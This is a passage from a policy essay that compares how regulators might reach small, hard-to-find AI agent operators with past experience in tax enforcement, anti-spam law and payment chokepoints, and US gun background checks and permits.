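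Over the next six years the move raised the tax that these firms paid by 127 per cent, after inflation. The extra administration cost about 1.5 per cent of the extra revenue. Tax payments by the firms that stayed in the ordinary offices changed little, so the new offices' gains don't seem to have come at the expense of the ordinary ones. To raise as much corporate income tax by other means, Indonesia would have had to increase the top rates on all firms by 8 percentage points. The comparison is weaker than an experiment, because officials may have picked firms with good prospects, and the files they used to select them no longer exist. But the two groups had followed very similar trends before the move.

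The gain probably came from easing a problem like the one in Spain. Ordinary Indonesian tax offices had so few staff that they concentrated on their largest firms, so a growing firm could expect more letters and audits. That gave it a reason to stay small or keep part of its business off the books. The new offices had enough staff to treat their firms about equally, whatever their size, so growth no longer brought extra scrutiny. Firms that moved went on to report higher revenue, higher costs and more permanent employees, which is consistent with their reporting business they had previously hidden.

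The "medium" firms were still large by Indonesian standards, since the new offices covered only 4 per cent of the country's firms. The study supports extending close scrutiny from the largest companies to the next few thousand, all of which the tax authority could already find. A regulator of AI deployers might well gain more from doing the same than from inspecting the largest bank yet again. It can learn little from Indonesia's experience about a man running three agents on a rented server, who is more like a street trader.

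### Evasion at the top

People with large incomes can sometimes hide them from the IRS. The Congressional Research Service compares an engineer on a salary of $500,000 with a sole proprietor who makes $500,000 from a business. The engineer's employer reports the salary and withholds the tax, while the proprietor may be the only person who tells the IRS about the profits, and so has a much better chance of getting away with evasion. Johns and Slemrod found in 2010 that the 5 per cent of American households with the highest incomes were responsible for 51 per cent of all misreported income in 2001, so hidden income is far from confined to small traders.

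Even that study may have understated the problem, because it relied on the IRS's random audits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Guyton and colleagues showed in 2021 that these audits miss much of the evasion by the richest taxpayers. Rich people can keep money in offshore accounts or route it through partnerships and similar businesses, and auditors often fail to trace it in a standard examination. Some people disclosed foreign bank accounts soon after a random audit, when an unrelated policy change gave them a reason to. The auditors had failed to find offshore wealth for 93 per cent of them. Guyton and colleagues also looked at the 0.01 per cent of taxpayers who had reported the most income in 2010. The IRS's ordinary enforcement audits covered only a sample of this group, but they found more evasion than the official method had implied for the entire group.

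The IRS acknowledges that it also lacks the data to fully cover foreign income, illegal activities and digital assets in its official estimate of the tax gap. Its commissioner estimated in 2021 that the true gap could be as large as $1 trillion a year with harder-to-trace sources included, according to CRFB's *Primer*, a guide from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington think tank. An authority's estimate of its own coverage is least reliable for the people it has little data on, and a regulator that tries to count AI agents will have the same problem.

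The evidence on rich taxpayers also weakens the assumption that a rule on large deployers works once the regulator has identified them. A bank can't hide from the regulator, but it can make its conduct hard to understand by arranging its affairs so that a routine inspection of its agents finds nothing wrong.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

The Costa Rican scheme is the closest parallel to a rule that reaches small operators through AI companies. A few card companies already handled the money and kept the records for many shops. Through these companies, the government changed the shops' behaviour without sending an inspector to any of them.

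But the card companies had an easier job than a model provider would have. They report sales figures, which the tax authority can compare with the shop's return. A provider that sees an agent searching a company's network for weaknesses has to judge whether the agent is working for a criminal or for a security consultant the company has hired, and it has no second record to check against. Withholding may therefore be a better model than reporting. A provider could refuse risky tasks to every customer and lift the restriction for those who prove they have a good reason, much as a Costa Rican shop has to claim its money back. This would place some burden on honest customers, as withholding does on honest shops.

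Any such scheme also needs intermediaries that obey the law. Employers and workers could often gain by agreeing to hide wages, and Cui asks why most firms don't. A common answer is that large firms are more likely to be caught. Cui prefers a broader explanation, in which firms depend on the legal system to hold together as organisations and so tend to obey tax law for the same reasons they obey other laws. Both explanations fit a hospital or a well-known AI company, but they give little reason to trust a small inference host abroad whose customers chose it because it doesn't check who they are or what they do.

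Even where the intermediaries are honest, tax is a poor guide to preventing catastrophes, because the authority can demand unpaid tax years later, with interest, but no audit could undo the release of a pathogen. The loss from each evader is also limited. Fraudulent refunds aside, a plumber who pays nothing costs the treasury only what he owed. The United States government continues to function even though it never collects about 13 per cent of the federal tax it is owed.

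## Spam: the CAN-SPAM Act, mail filters and card payments

A tax authority usually knows who its taxpayers are, even if it doesn't know what they earned. A spammer can hide his name, his country and the computer he is using, so spam is a harder test of whether rules can reach people a regulator can't find.

### What the Act required

The Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing (CAN-SPAM) Act took effect in the United States on 1 January 2004. It lets a company email any number of strangers without their consent, as long as each message has accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a physical address and a working way to opt out, and makes clear that it is an advertisement. If someone opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop emailing them. The Act also created five federal crimes for worse conduct, such as sending spam through other people's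 computers without permission.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act together with the Department of Justice, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet service providers. People who receive spam can't sue under the Act. According to the FTC's 2005 report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act*, the agency brought 20 cases in the Act's first two years, and the other enforcers brought more than 30.

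Drawing on more than 60 of its spam cases, the FTC described three hurdles for investigators. They have to identify and locate the spammer, prove that he is legally responsible for the messages, and then collect money from him. The Act has no exemption for small senders, so the senders it misses are those who are hidden or abroad.

### Retailers complied and spammers did not

In December 2004 FTC staff created three email accounts and used each to sign up for offers from 100 leading online retailers. Six weeks later they asked the retailers to stop. The FTC reported that all the retailers that had sent mail offered a way to opt out, and 89 per cent of them honoured all three requests. A later audit of the top 200 online retailers by the Online Trust Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 10 per cent were breaking American and Canadian spam law.

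The Register's *CAN-SPAM means we can spam* (2004) reports that MX Logic, a mail-filtering company, checked more than 1,000 unsolicited commercial messages from the CAN-SPAM Act's first week and found three that complied. Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009) cites a study by Grimes that took one sample about six months after the Act began and another after two years.

| Senders | What the researchers checked | Share that complied |
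|---|---|---|
| 100 leading online retailers, 2004–05 | Opt-out requests | 89% |
| Unsolicited commercial email, January 2004 | The Act's requirements as a whole | about 0.3% |
| Unsolicited commercial email, mid-2004 | The Act's requirements as a whole | 14.3% |
| Unsolicited commercial email, two years after the Act began | The Act's requirements as a whole | 5.7% |

The table slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the retailers had to pass only one test. They were also writing to people who had asked for their offers, so most of this mail was never a nuisance. Nobody had run the same test on them before 2004. A commentary in MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute* called the result hardly surprising, since big retailers have too much at stake. Some of them would probably have honoured opt-outs without a law.

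Kigerl also measured the volume of spam, using an archive of 2.07 million messages received between 1998 and 2008 by bait addresses set up to attract spammers. The Act had no observable effect on volume. Opt-out links and postal addresses became no more common in spam. Honest subject lines became rarer, although that decline had begun in 2002, before the Act passed, and his software was poor at recognising honest subject lines.

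His finding on volume is weaker than it sounds because spam rose and fell so much from month to month. Given the standard error, his estimate is consistent with anything from a halving of spam when the Act took effect to a rise of about two-thirds, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Kigerl later took a more favourable view. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), he compared 5.5 million messages with news reports of enforcement in each month up to November 2013. More trials and convictions predicted less spam the following month, but fines did not. More total days in detention also predicted less spam, while more news stories about detentions predicted more. Kigerl suggests that very short detentions made the punishment look trivial. This is a guess based on correlations, and something else could have affected both spam and enforcement.

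Many spammers had substantial incomes. If they could treat a fine as a business expense, assuming it was collected at all, Shavell's analysis of people too poor to pay damages does not explain the problem.

Prosecutions may also have pushed spam abroad. *Email spam origins* (2016), another study by Kigerl, found that more CAN-SPAM trials and more media attention predicted less spam linked to the United States, especially through American domain names. Some American spammers may have given up, but others could have produced the same pattern by registering their next domains in other countries, which would not have reduced the spam people received.

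The Act bound senders with reputations to protect and had at most a modest effect on the rest. This was a serious weakness because the rest sent nearly all the spam, which made up 80 per cent of email messages in the third quarter of 2004, according to an estimate cited in the FTC's report. Large firms may well account for a much bigger share of AI agent activity than retailers did of email, in which case the same kind of rule would achieve more.

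### Filtering mail without finding the sender

People nevertheless received less spam. America Online, then one of the largest American internet providers, said that its members received 75 per cent less in 2004 than in 2003. The amount sent fell much less, if it fell at all. MessageLabs, a security company, found that spam's share of email rose after the Act took effect, then fell back to 65 per cent by July 2005, slightly above its level when the Act began.

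Most of the difference came from filters, which internet providers applied to both outgoing and incoming mail. By 2004 spammers were sending an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of spam through "zombies", ordinary people's computers that they had infected and taken over. A zombie could avoid scrutiny by its owner's internet provider by sending messages directly to the recipient's provider, through a channel called port 25. Many providers blocked that channel, which forced zombies to use the provider's own mail server, and then limited how many messages each customer could send. One provider told the FTC that these two steps brought the share of spam leaving its network through zombies close to zero. But spammers could still use infected computers on the networks of any of the world's thousands of providers that did nothing.

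The recipient's provider had a stronger reason to act, because its own customers were complaining. Some providers told the FTC that they refused more than 80 per cent of incoming email at the point of connection because it came from addresses they associated with spam. They then examined the content of the rest and deleted suspicious messages or moved them to a junk folder. They could do all this without identifying the spammer. They could also block a legitimate message, such as a job offer, by mistake, and the junk folder was partly a way to limit that damage.

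In February 2024 Google and Yahoo started to set conditions for senders. Google's strictest rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, which means proving that it comes from the domain it claims to come from. They must also let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 per cent. Google can reject mail from senders who ignore the rules.

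The unsubscribe rule is much like the opt-out duty that Congress imposed twenty years earlier, but Google can enforce it by refusing a sender's mail, whereas the FTC has to find the sender and go to court. Google reported that its users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of about 265 billion. Spam could have fallen by much less, because spammers can buy their own domains and authenticate the mail they send. Authentication mainly stops them from sending mail that appears to come from a bank's domain, and makes it easier to give each domain a reputation.

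Spammers still send enormous amounts of mail. Kaspersky, a security company, classed about 47 per cent of the world's email as spam in 2024. Kigerl cites a Microsoft report from 2009 that put the figure at 97 per cent, but the two companies saw different mail and may have counted blocked messages differently, so spam's share may not have halved. Email remains usable because most spam never reaches an inbox.

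### Cutting off McColo

Some defenders targeted the spammers' suppliers. In 2008 spammers controlled several of the largest networks of infected computers through servers at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, showed evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November without an order from any court or regulator. Spam around the world fell by more than half almost overnight.

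The effect lasted about four months. The computers remained infected, and the people who controlled them found new hosts for their servers. By late March 2009, Google's figures showed spam back at its earlier level. A chokepoint gives lasting control only if its users can't easily replace it, and there were plenty of other hosting companies.

### Following the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something scarcer, using nearly a billion web links they had collected from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites, picked out those selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software, and grouped them into 45 affiliate programmes. These sales organisations ran the shops and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

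A single sale could involve many countries. In one of the paper's examples, a network of infected computers sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The customer entered his card details on a site in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

To identify the banks, Levchenko and colleagues tried to buy goods 120 times, using a different prepaid Visa card each time, and 76 of the payments were authorised. The card issuer could then tell them which acquiring bank (the bank that accepts card payments on a shop's behalf) had handled each one. Only 13 acquiring banks appeared. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam that advertised each programme.

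The 95 per cent figure covers only the three kinds of goods in the study, which accounted for 38 per cent of the links. It also rests on the assumption that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which was true of the purchases with two exceptions. Spam that carries a virus or steals a password needs no acquiring bank, and the FTC had already warned in 2005 that spam was becoming more malicious.

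Levchenko and colleagues argued that defenders should judge a target by how much it costs a spammer to replace it and how much revenue the spammer loses in the meantime. The figures below come from their study and from *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a later study by some of the same researchers.

| What the spammer loses | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
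| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, and often under $1 |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | Available on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to take such customers | Days or weeks, and sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank holds back |

Customers can dispute a card payment months later, so a bank that accepts a risky merchant commonly holds back 10 per cent of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A merchant who loses the account may lose that money too.

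Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. McCoy and colleagues observed what happened when companies tried something similar.

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and other high-risk merchants, and raised its fines. Card networks had also agreed to act on complaints from brand owners. A software company, for example, could buy a pirated copy of its own product and report the sale. The card network would trace the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face a fine.

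McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years and attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded. In November 2011 a major software manufacturer began a thorough campaign of complaints. The sellers of pirated software rushed to find new banks, and eleven they hadn't used before appeared in the data, but many orders were refused. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the campaign had "decimated" card sales of counterfeit software. Some of the refusals may have come from sellers who had learned to spot investigators, and a Latvian bank that several programmes relied on collapsed at about the same time. But the researchers also read the sellers' forums to check what their purchases showed.

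Pharmacies suffered less, because the companies complaining about them were less thorough. Some programmes closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment. Several of the largest moved together from one bank in Azerbaijan to another, and then to a third. Others moved to banks in Georgia, Mauritius and China. Targeting payment was much more effective than targeting hosting, but it worked well only when somebody kept watching and complaining.

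Sellers can also stop using cards. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used a leaked customer database to study vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service switched to Bitcoin, but its existing customers were unlikely to do the same. Customers' habits limited the seller's options, as they did for the Costa Rican shops that kept their card machines.

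### How much was due to the law?

The FTC claimed in 2005 that rigorous law enforcement had deterred spammers. But Lydia Parnes, who ran its consumer-protection bureau, said it was very hard to separate the law's effect on spam from that of better technology, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC: Progress Being Made on Spam, Can-Spam Helps*.

Evidence since then suggests that private companies did more against spam than the Act did. Internet providers could filter mail without the Act, two network companies disconnected McColo without a court order, and Visa enforced its rules through contracts with banks. Kigerl's later results are consistent with prosecutions having some effect, but a much smaller one than a filter that rejects most mail before delivery.

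The law still helped indirectly, especially with payments. Trademark and medicines law determined which sales a brand owner could complain about, and a White House official helped to bring the card networks and brand owners together. Levchenko and colleagues noted that selling such goods might be legal in the countries where the acquiring banks were. Visa could act there anyway, because a bank in Baku had to follow Visa's rules to accept its cards. This is close to the indirect regulation that Goldsmith described in 1998, except that a company did most of the regulating.

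### Harm that needs neither volume nor payment

All these methods exploit spam's very thin profit margins. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues write in *Spamalytics* that spam's entire value rests on the chance that a message leads to a sale. In one operation that Kigerl cites, only one message in 12.5 million did. Suppose a buyer spends $100 and the spammer gets a 40 per cent commission, which is typical for medicines. He earns $40 for 12.5 million messages, or $3.20 per million. If better filters stop nine-tenths of the messages that used to get through, he earns 32 cents per million. If sending a million messages costs more than that, his business fails even though some of them still get through.

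Like spam, many harmful uses of AI agents would depend on services that can block them. An agent that runs a fake shop has to reach thousands of people and collect their money, so mail filters can stop its messages and card networks can refuse its payments even if nobody finds its owner. Websites could play a similar role by identifying or blocking agents.

If a defence stops 99 per cent of a spammer's attempts, he loses 99 per cent of his revenue and gives up. But someone who wants to destroy a hospital's records needs to get through only once. If he can make 300 attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, he has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice a defender might notice the first few failures and block the rest, so a fast response matters much more against this attacker than against a spammer. The defence still has to be far better than a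 good spam filter, and cutting off income won't deter an attacker who never expected any.

He may still have to spend money, so payment companies may have a role. Card networks could require inference hosts to check for abuse, as Visa required banks to check pharmacies, and a host that refused would lose its card payments. The vDOS study suggests that many casual customers would not switch to Bitcoin to keep using such a host. A person planning a serious attack has more reason to switch, and someone who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware has no host to pay.

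Access to a model is also easier to replace than a bank account in some cases. A customer who loses his account with one host of an open-weight model can often switch to another in minutes by changing a web address and a password in his agent's settings, so the loss is about as serious for him as losing a domain name was for a spammer. A model that only one developer supplies is a much stronger chokepoint, as long as no open-weight model can do the same job.

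## Firearms: licensed dealers and private sales

A criminal may need to obtain a gun only once, because it can work for decades, whereas a spammer needs his suppliers every day. American gun law focuses on the sale and places most of its duties on licensed dealers. The authorities know who these dealers are and can inspect them, as they can with large deployers of AI agents. Private owners who sell their guns are much harder to monitor, and federal law places few requirements on them.

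### What the law asks of each seller

Anyone in the business of selling guns in the United States needs a federal licence. A buyer at a licensed dealer shows identification and fills in a form declaring, for example, that they have no felony conviction. The dealer then asks the FBI or a state agency to check the buyer against records of convictions, domestic-violence orders and other legal bars. If the FBI hasn't finished within three days, the dealer may sell the gun anyway. The dealer writes down the serial number and keeps the form.

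These checks began in 1994 under the Brady Act, and the present computerised system started in 1998. By October 2019 the FBI had denied nearly 1.7 million sales, according to The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters. It made more than half of those denials because of the buyer's criminal record.

If the man later sells his pistol to a neighbour, federal law doesn't require a background check or a record of the sale. He may not sell it to someone he has reason to think is barred from owning a gun, but he has no duty to find out. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) write in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* that survey estimates suggest 28 to 43 per cent of guns come from somewhere other than a licensed dealer.

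Many states go further. Some require universal background checks, meaning that a private seller must also have the buyer checked, usually by taking the gun to a dealer who runs the check for a fee. Others require a permit to purchase, which the buyer must get in advance, generally from the police. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, counts seven states that required a permit for every kind of gun in 2022 and ten more that had universal checks without such a permit. In most of the remaining states, at least some private sales required neither a check nor a permit.

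### How criminals get their guns

In 2016 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed 24,848 people in state and federal prisons. About a fifth of prisoners had a gun during the offence that put them there. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, report where those prisoners got their guns.

| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43.2% |
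| Family, friends or a gift | 25.3% |
| Shops, pawnbrokers, flea markets and gun shows | 10.1% |
| Theft | 6.4% |
| Other, including guns found at the scene | 17.4% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some prisoners gave several sources. Only 8.2 per cent had dealt with a licensed dealer at a shop or show, and most of them said they had gone through a background check. Gun shows, which feature in many arguments about private sales, supplied 0.8 per cent.

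These figures give an estimate of k, the hazard of activity outside the rule relative to activity inside it. If dealers supply 57 to 72 per cent of all guns but only 8 per cent of the guns that prisoners carried, a gun from another source is about 15 to 29 times as likely to end up with someone imprisoned for an armed offence. The estimate is rough because it combines two surveys that count different things. For instance, a gun that a robber picks up at the scene would not appear in a survey of gun owners. But the gap is too large to be explained by such differences alone.

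k can be high even when the checks on dealers work, because the checks push dangerous buyers towards other sources. A man with a felony conviction has a good reason to avoid a shop that will look up his name. Without the checks, more criminals would probably shop at dealers and k would be lower, but crime might be no lower.

The retail share also varies with the crime. Among prisoners who had a gun, about one in seven of those serving time for homicide had got it from a retail source, compared with about 4 per cent of those serving time for robbery. Some homicides happen in quarrels, when a person who had not planned a crime uses a gun he already owns. A check at the shop would have found no reason to refuse him the sale.

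Prisoners may lie, and 30 per cent of those approached for interviews did not take part. However, smaller studies in Chicago had similar findings. *Sources of guns to dangerous people* (Cook, Pollack and Parker, 2015) is based on anonymous interviews with 99 inmates of the Cook County Jail. According to slides for Cook's talk *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (2015), the sheriff chose inmates with a history of involvement in guns and gangs, most of whom had long records. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that only two of the 99 had bought a gun at a gun store.

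The sample was small and far from random. Cook (2016), in a conference paper also called *Sources of Guns to Dangerous People*, gives a figure of 11 per cent for Chicago gun offenders more generally. In *Key Findings*, Cook, Pollack and White (2019) summarise a later survey of 221 Chicago residents in Illinois prisons. It found that 48 per cent had bought or traded for their gun, 14 per cent had received it as a gift and 6 per cent had stolen it. So most of these guns changed hands with the previous holder's consent.

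America's 1st Freedom, a magazine of the National Rifle Association, took the jail interviews as evidence against universal checks. In *Wouldn't It Be A Good Idea To Ask The Criminals Where They Get Their Guns?* (2015), it pointed out that few inmates had used shops, gun shows or the internet, partly because they feared being robbed by a stranger or caught in a police sting. If criminals don't buy from strangers at gun shows, checks there will hardly affect them.

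That is a good argument against expecting much from a law that covers only gun shows. A universal law also covers a sale between two friends in a car park, which is much closer to how these men got their guns. But it can add little coverage in practice, because a seller who supplies a gang member is often breaking several laws already and is unlikely to drive to a dealer for a background check. Charbonneau and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 22 per cent of gun owners had got their latest gun without a check, even in states that require one.

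### Guns that come out of licensed shops

Nearly every gun on the street, apart from home-made ones, was once in a licensed dealer's stock. To trace a gun found at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) reads the maker's name and the serial number, then asks the maker which distributor received the gun, asks the distributor which dealer received it, and asks the dealer to name the buyer. The records usually stop after that first retail sale. The prison survey starts with the last person to acquire the gun, so it misses the dealer's part in most cases.

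In *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), the ATF reported that 1.2 per cent of dealers accounted for 57 per cent of the guns traced to active dealers in 1998. Some of those shops just sold many guns, and a trace does not prove that a dealer did anything wrong. The police also choose which guns to submit for tracing. Even so, most dealers had no traces that year, so an inspector with little time could start with about a thousand shops instead of more than 80,000.

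People who would fail a background check commonly get guns through straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys the gun for them. Charbonneau and colleagues, citing the ATF, call straw purchasers the second most common source of crime guns. The buyer lies on a federal form, but the check works as designed and the buyer passes. A careful dealer might notice that a customer's boyfriend is choosing the gun, or that she is buying her fifth identical pistol in a month, but a careless or corrupt dealer will sell it to her anyway.

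In Chicago, two of every five guns police recovered from crimes came from Illinois dealers, mostly in suburban Cook County, according to UChicago News. Many of the people who ended up carrying those guns would never have gone into the shops, but a rule that made the dealers more careful could still have reduced those people's supply of guns.

This makes covered and uncovered activity harder to separate. In the earlier formula, displacement meant that customers left the covered sector because of a rule, but licensed dealers supply the uncovered market even when no customers leave. Dealers seem almost irrelevant if harm is counted by the last seller, yet they were the first sellers of most crime guns. Stricter supervision of the few shops with many traces may therefore reduce harm outside the covered sector as well as inside it. Pollack, one of the Chicago researchers, told UChicago News that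 finding every gun seems hopeless but interfering with the transactions seems less so.

### What background checks and permits achieved

In 1994 the Brady Act introduced checks and a waiting period in 32 states. The other 18 states and the District of Columbia already had similar rules. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared deaths in the two groups from 1985 to 1997 and found no detectable difference in adult homicide. Gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell by about 6 per cent more in the states where the Act brought in new rules, possibly because of the waiting period.

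The comparison has one important weakness. If traffickers had been buying guns in the South and selling them in New York, checks in the South would also have protected New Yorkers. Homicide would then have fallen in both groups of states, and comparing them would hide the benefit.

Universal checks have produced similarly disappointing results. In 1991, California extended checks to private sales and barred people convicted of certain violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues (2019) compared the state with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier death rates had followed a similar trend. They found no net change in firearm homicide over the ten years after the laws changed. Gun suicides fell, but so did suicides by other methods, which suggests that something other than the gun laws contributed to the decline.

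Charbonneau and colleagues used a version of the same method for Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, which introduced universal checks between 2013 and 2018. They measured robberies and assaults with guns because these are much more common than gun homicides, so an effect might be easier to see. They also measured knife assaults and robberies without guns, which the laws should not affect. None of the four measures clearly changed.

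The study estimated that the laws increased gun robberies by 0.5 per 100,000 people, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more. The average rate was around 30 per 100,000, so the laws could have cut gun robberies by almost a third, or increased them by more than a quarter, without the study detecting it.

Permits to purchase look more promising. Siegel used data from 48 states from 1976 to 2022 to compare changes in homicide in states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that did not. The main results appear below, with estimates from two individual states.

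| Law | Estimated change in firearm homicide |
|---|---|
| Universal checks without a permit, 48 states | +3.7% (95% interval −5.3% to +13.6%) |
| Permit for all guns, 48 states | −18.3% (95% interval −32.0% to −1.9%) |
| Connecticut adopts a permit law, 1995 | −40% |
| Missouri repeals its permit law, 2007 | +23% |

The Connecticut figure comes from another synthetic comparison. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* notes that a simpler method also showed a fall, but a smaller one. Business Insider reports the Missouri figure. Homicide fell when Connecticut adopted a permit law and rose when Missouri dropped its own, and these opposite changes are harder to explain by a general trend.

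Permits may work better. Siegel points out that an applicant usually has to deal with a law-enforcement agency in person. A woman buying for her boyfriend may be willing to lie to a shop assistant but not to a police officer. Siegel also notes that the agency searches state records, which are more likely than the federal database to show a misdemeanour conviction or a restraining order. A permit also makes it easier for an honest private seller to comply, because the seller can ask to see it.

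Another possible explanation for why crime didn't fall is that private sellers didn't start running the checks that the universal check laws required. Charbonneau and colleagues cite research showing that the number of checks in Colorado and Washington changed little after the laws took effect. Studies of individuals suggest that denying a gun to someone who is barred from having one does reduce the risk of later crime, but a law can't produce that benefit if sellers don't run the checks.

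The difference could also come partly from the states themselves. Siegel's seven permit states had lower firearm homicide rates than the rest of the country before they required permits, and he acknowledges those rates may already have been falling in some states. The permit states also tend to have many other gun laws. He controlled for three of those and found no significant link between permits and homicides committed without guns, which supports his conclusion. But his interval for the effect of permits runs from a reduction of about a third to almost none.

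How researchers classify a state can also affect their results. Siegel counts California as a permit state in 2022, but the study of its 1991 law treats it as a test of universal checks. Older studies often combined the two kinds of law, so a benefit from permits could have appeared as a benefit from universal checks. That may partly explain why Charbonneau and colleagues list four multistate studies that linked universal checks to lower homicide and others that found no such link.

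RAND (2026), a research organisation, reviewed 207 studies for the fifth edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* and announced greater confidence that permit laws may reduce homicide. According to Napoletano's (2026) summary, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, RAND found "moderate" evidence that background checks by dealers reduce firearm homicide and that extending the checks to private sales reduces total homicide. It found only "limited" evidence that permit laws reduce either.

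RAND's ranking reflects how certain the evidence is, not how large the effect is, so it need not contradict the studies above. The Trace (2020) explained that in an earlier edition of the review, "moderate" meant that at least two studies supported a conclusion and none contradicted it. In the same article, Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on several of the permit studies, praised the review but objected that it grouped together laws that might have different effects.

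The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, complains in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report as anti-gun as first four* that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy run by a billionaire couple, has funded RAND's project since 2018. A funder's preferences are a reason to check the work, but they don't easily explain the null results for universal background checks, one of which comes from a study led by Charbonneau, a RAND researcher. Evidence that permits save lives would not resolve another objection, reported in the foundation's magazine, TheGunMag, that permits turn a constitutional right into a privilege the government can regulate.

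### Guns without serial numbers

Until 2022 a person could avoid both the dealer and the private seller by ordering a kit. Federal law regulated the frame or receiver, the part that holds a gun's firing mechanism, but companies sold almost finished frames with the other parts and the tools to complete them. They treated these kits as ordinary merchandise, so buyers went through no background check. The finished guns had no serial numbers, which is why they are commonly called "ghost guns".

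The ATF's 2022 rule classed a kit as a firearm if the buyer could readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers of these kits then needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Gorsuch's opinion described how someone who had never seen one such kit before assembled it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court decided only that the law allowed the ATF to regulate at least some kits, and left open how far the power extends to less complete parts.

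Police forces submitted about 1,600 suspected home-made guns to the ATF for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and about 27,000 in 2023. The number rose partly because officers learned to recognise and report such guns. Home-made guns made up only about one in twenty of the guns submitted in 2023, so ordinary manufactured guns remained far more common in crime even after years when anyone could order a kit without a background check.

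The kit rule works because the ATF can enforce it against kit sellers. A person with a 3D printer, however, can download a design and print the frame at home, and federal law generally allows anyone who may own a gun to make one for personal use without a licence. Most designs still need metal parts such as a barrel, but buyers can often order those without a background check. The ATF's totals combine kits with printed guns, so they don't show whether people who would once have bought a kit now print instead. If many do, the rule will have moved some activity from companies the ATF can inspect to private homes.

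### Where mass shooters got their guns

The evidence suggests that mass shooters often buy their guns legally, so the worst harm does not appear to come mainly from people outside the rules. With funding from the National Institute of Justice, Peterson and Densley built a database of people who committed public mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Where the source of the guns was known, 77 per cent had bought at least some of them legally, and 13 per cent had made an illegal purchase. Most of those who attacked schools had taken guns from relatives.

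The man who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the deadliest mass shooting in modern US history, had no criminal record and passed the checks when he bought his guns from licensed dealers. The gunman who killed nine people in a Charleston church in 2015 bought his pistol after the FBI missed the three-day deadline for his background check. A complete check would have stopped the sale. The gunman who killed seven people around Midland and Odessa, Texas, in 2019 had failed a dealer's check years earlier and later bought a rifle from a private seller. His case better supports the argument that leaving private sales out of the rules weakens them.

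The prison survey includes few mass shooters, partly because many die during the attack. It describes ordinary armed crime, in which offenders buy few of their guns directly from licensed dealers, so it is a poor guide to mass shootings, which are rarer and deadlier. In most mass shootings, the buyer was checked and passed. The check could not detect enough, which corresponds to a low e in the formula rather than low coverage. Private sales and street dealers matter more for ordinary shootings, which are much more common.

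Permits might help with some of these attackers, since police who interview an applicant could notice an obvious crisis. According to Napoletano, RAND found limited evidence that permit laws reduce mass shootings. These shootings are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to measure.

### A gun and a copied model

Guns are physical objects, which helps the ATF in ways that would not carry over to AI agents. The maker stamps each gun with a serial number, and only one person can use it at a time. A straw buyer who wants to arm 20 people must obtain 20 guns, and each purchase gives a dealer another chance to notice. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can give copies to any number of people, and no copy needs a serial number that can be traced to him. The ATF could therefore reduce the supply of guns considerably by concentrating on the 1 per cent of dealers with the most traces,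 whereas a single leak can be enough to spread a model.

The comparison is closer for an agent that runs through a commercial account. A person with a clean record could open an account for someone the provider had banned, much as a straw buyer buys a gun for someone who would fail the background check. But the provider can close the account later, while a gun dealer checks a buyer once and can't take the gun back if the buyer becomes dangerous.

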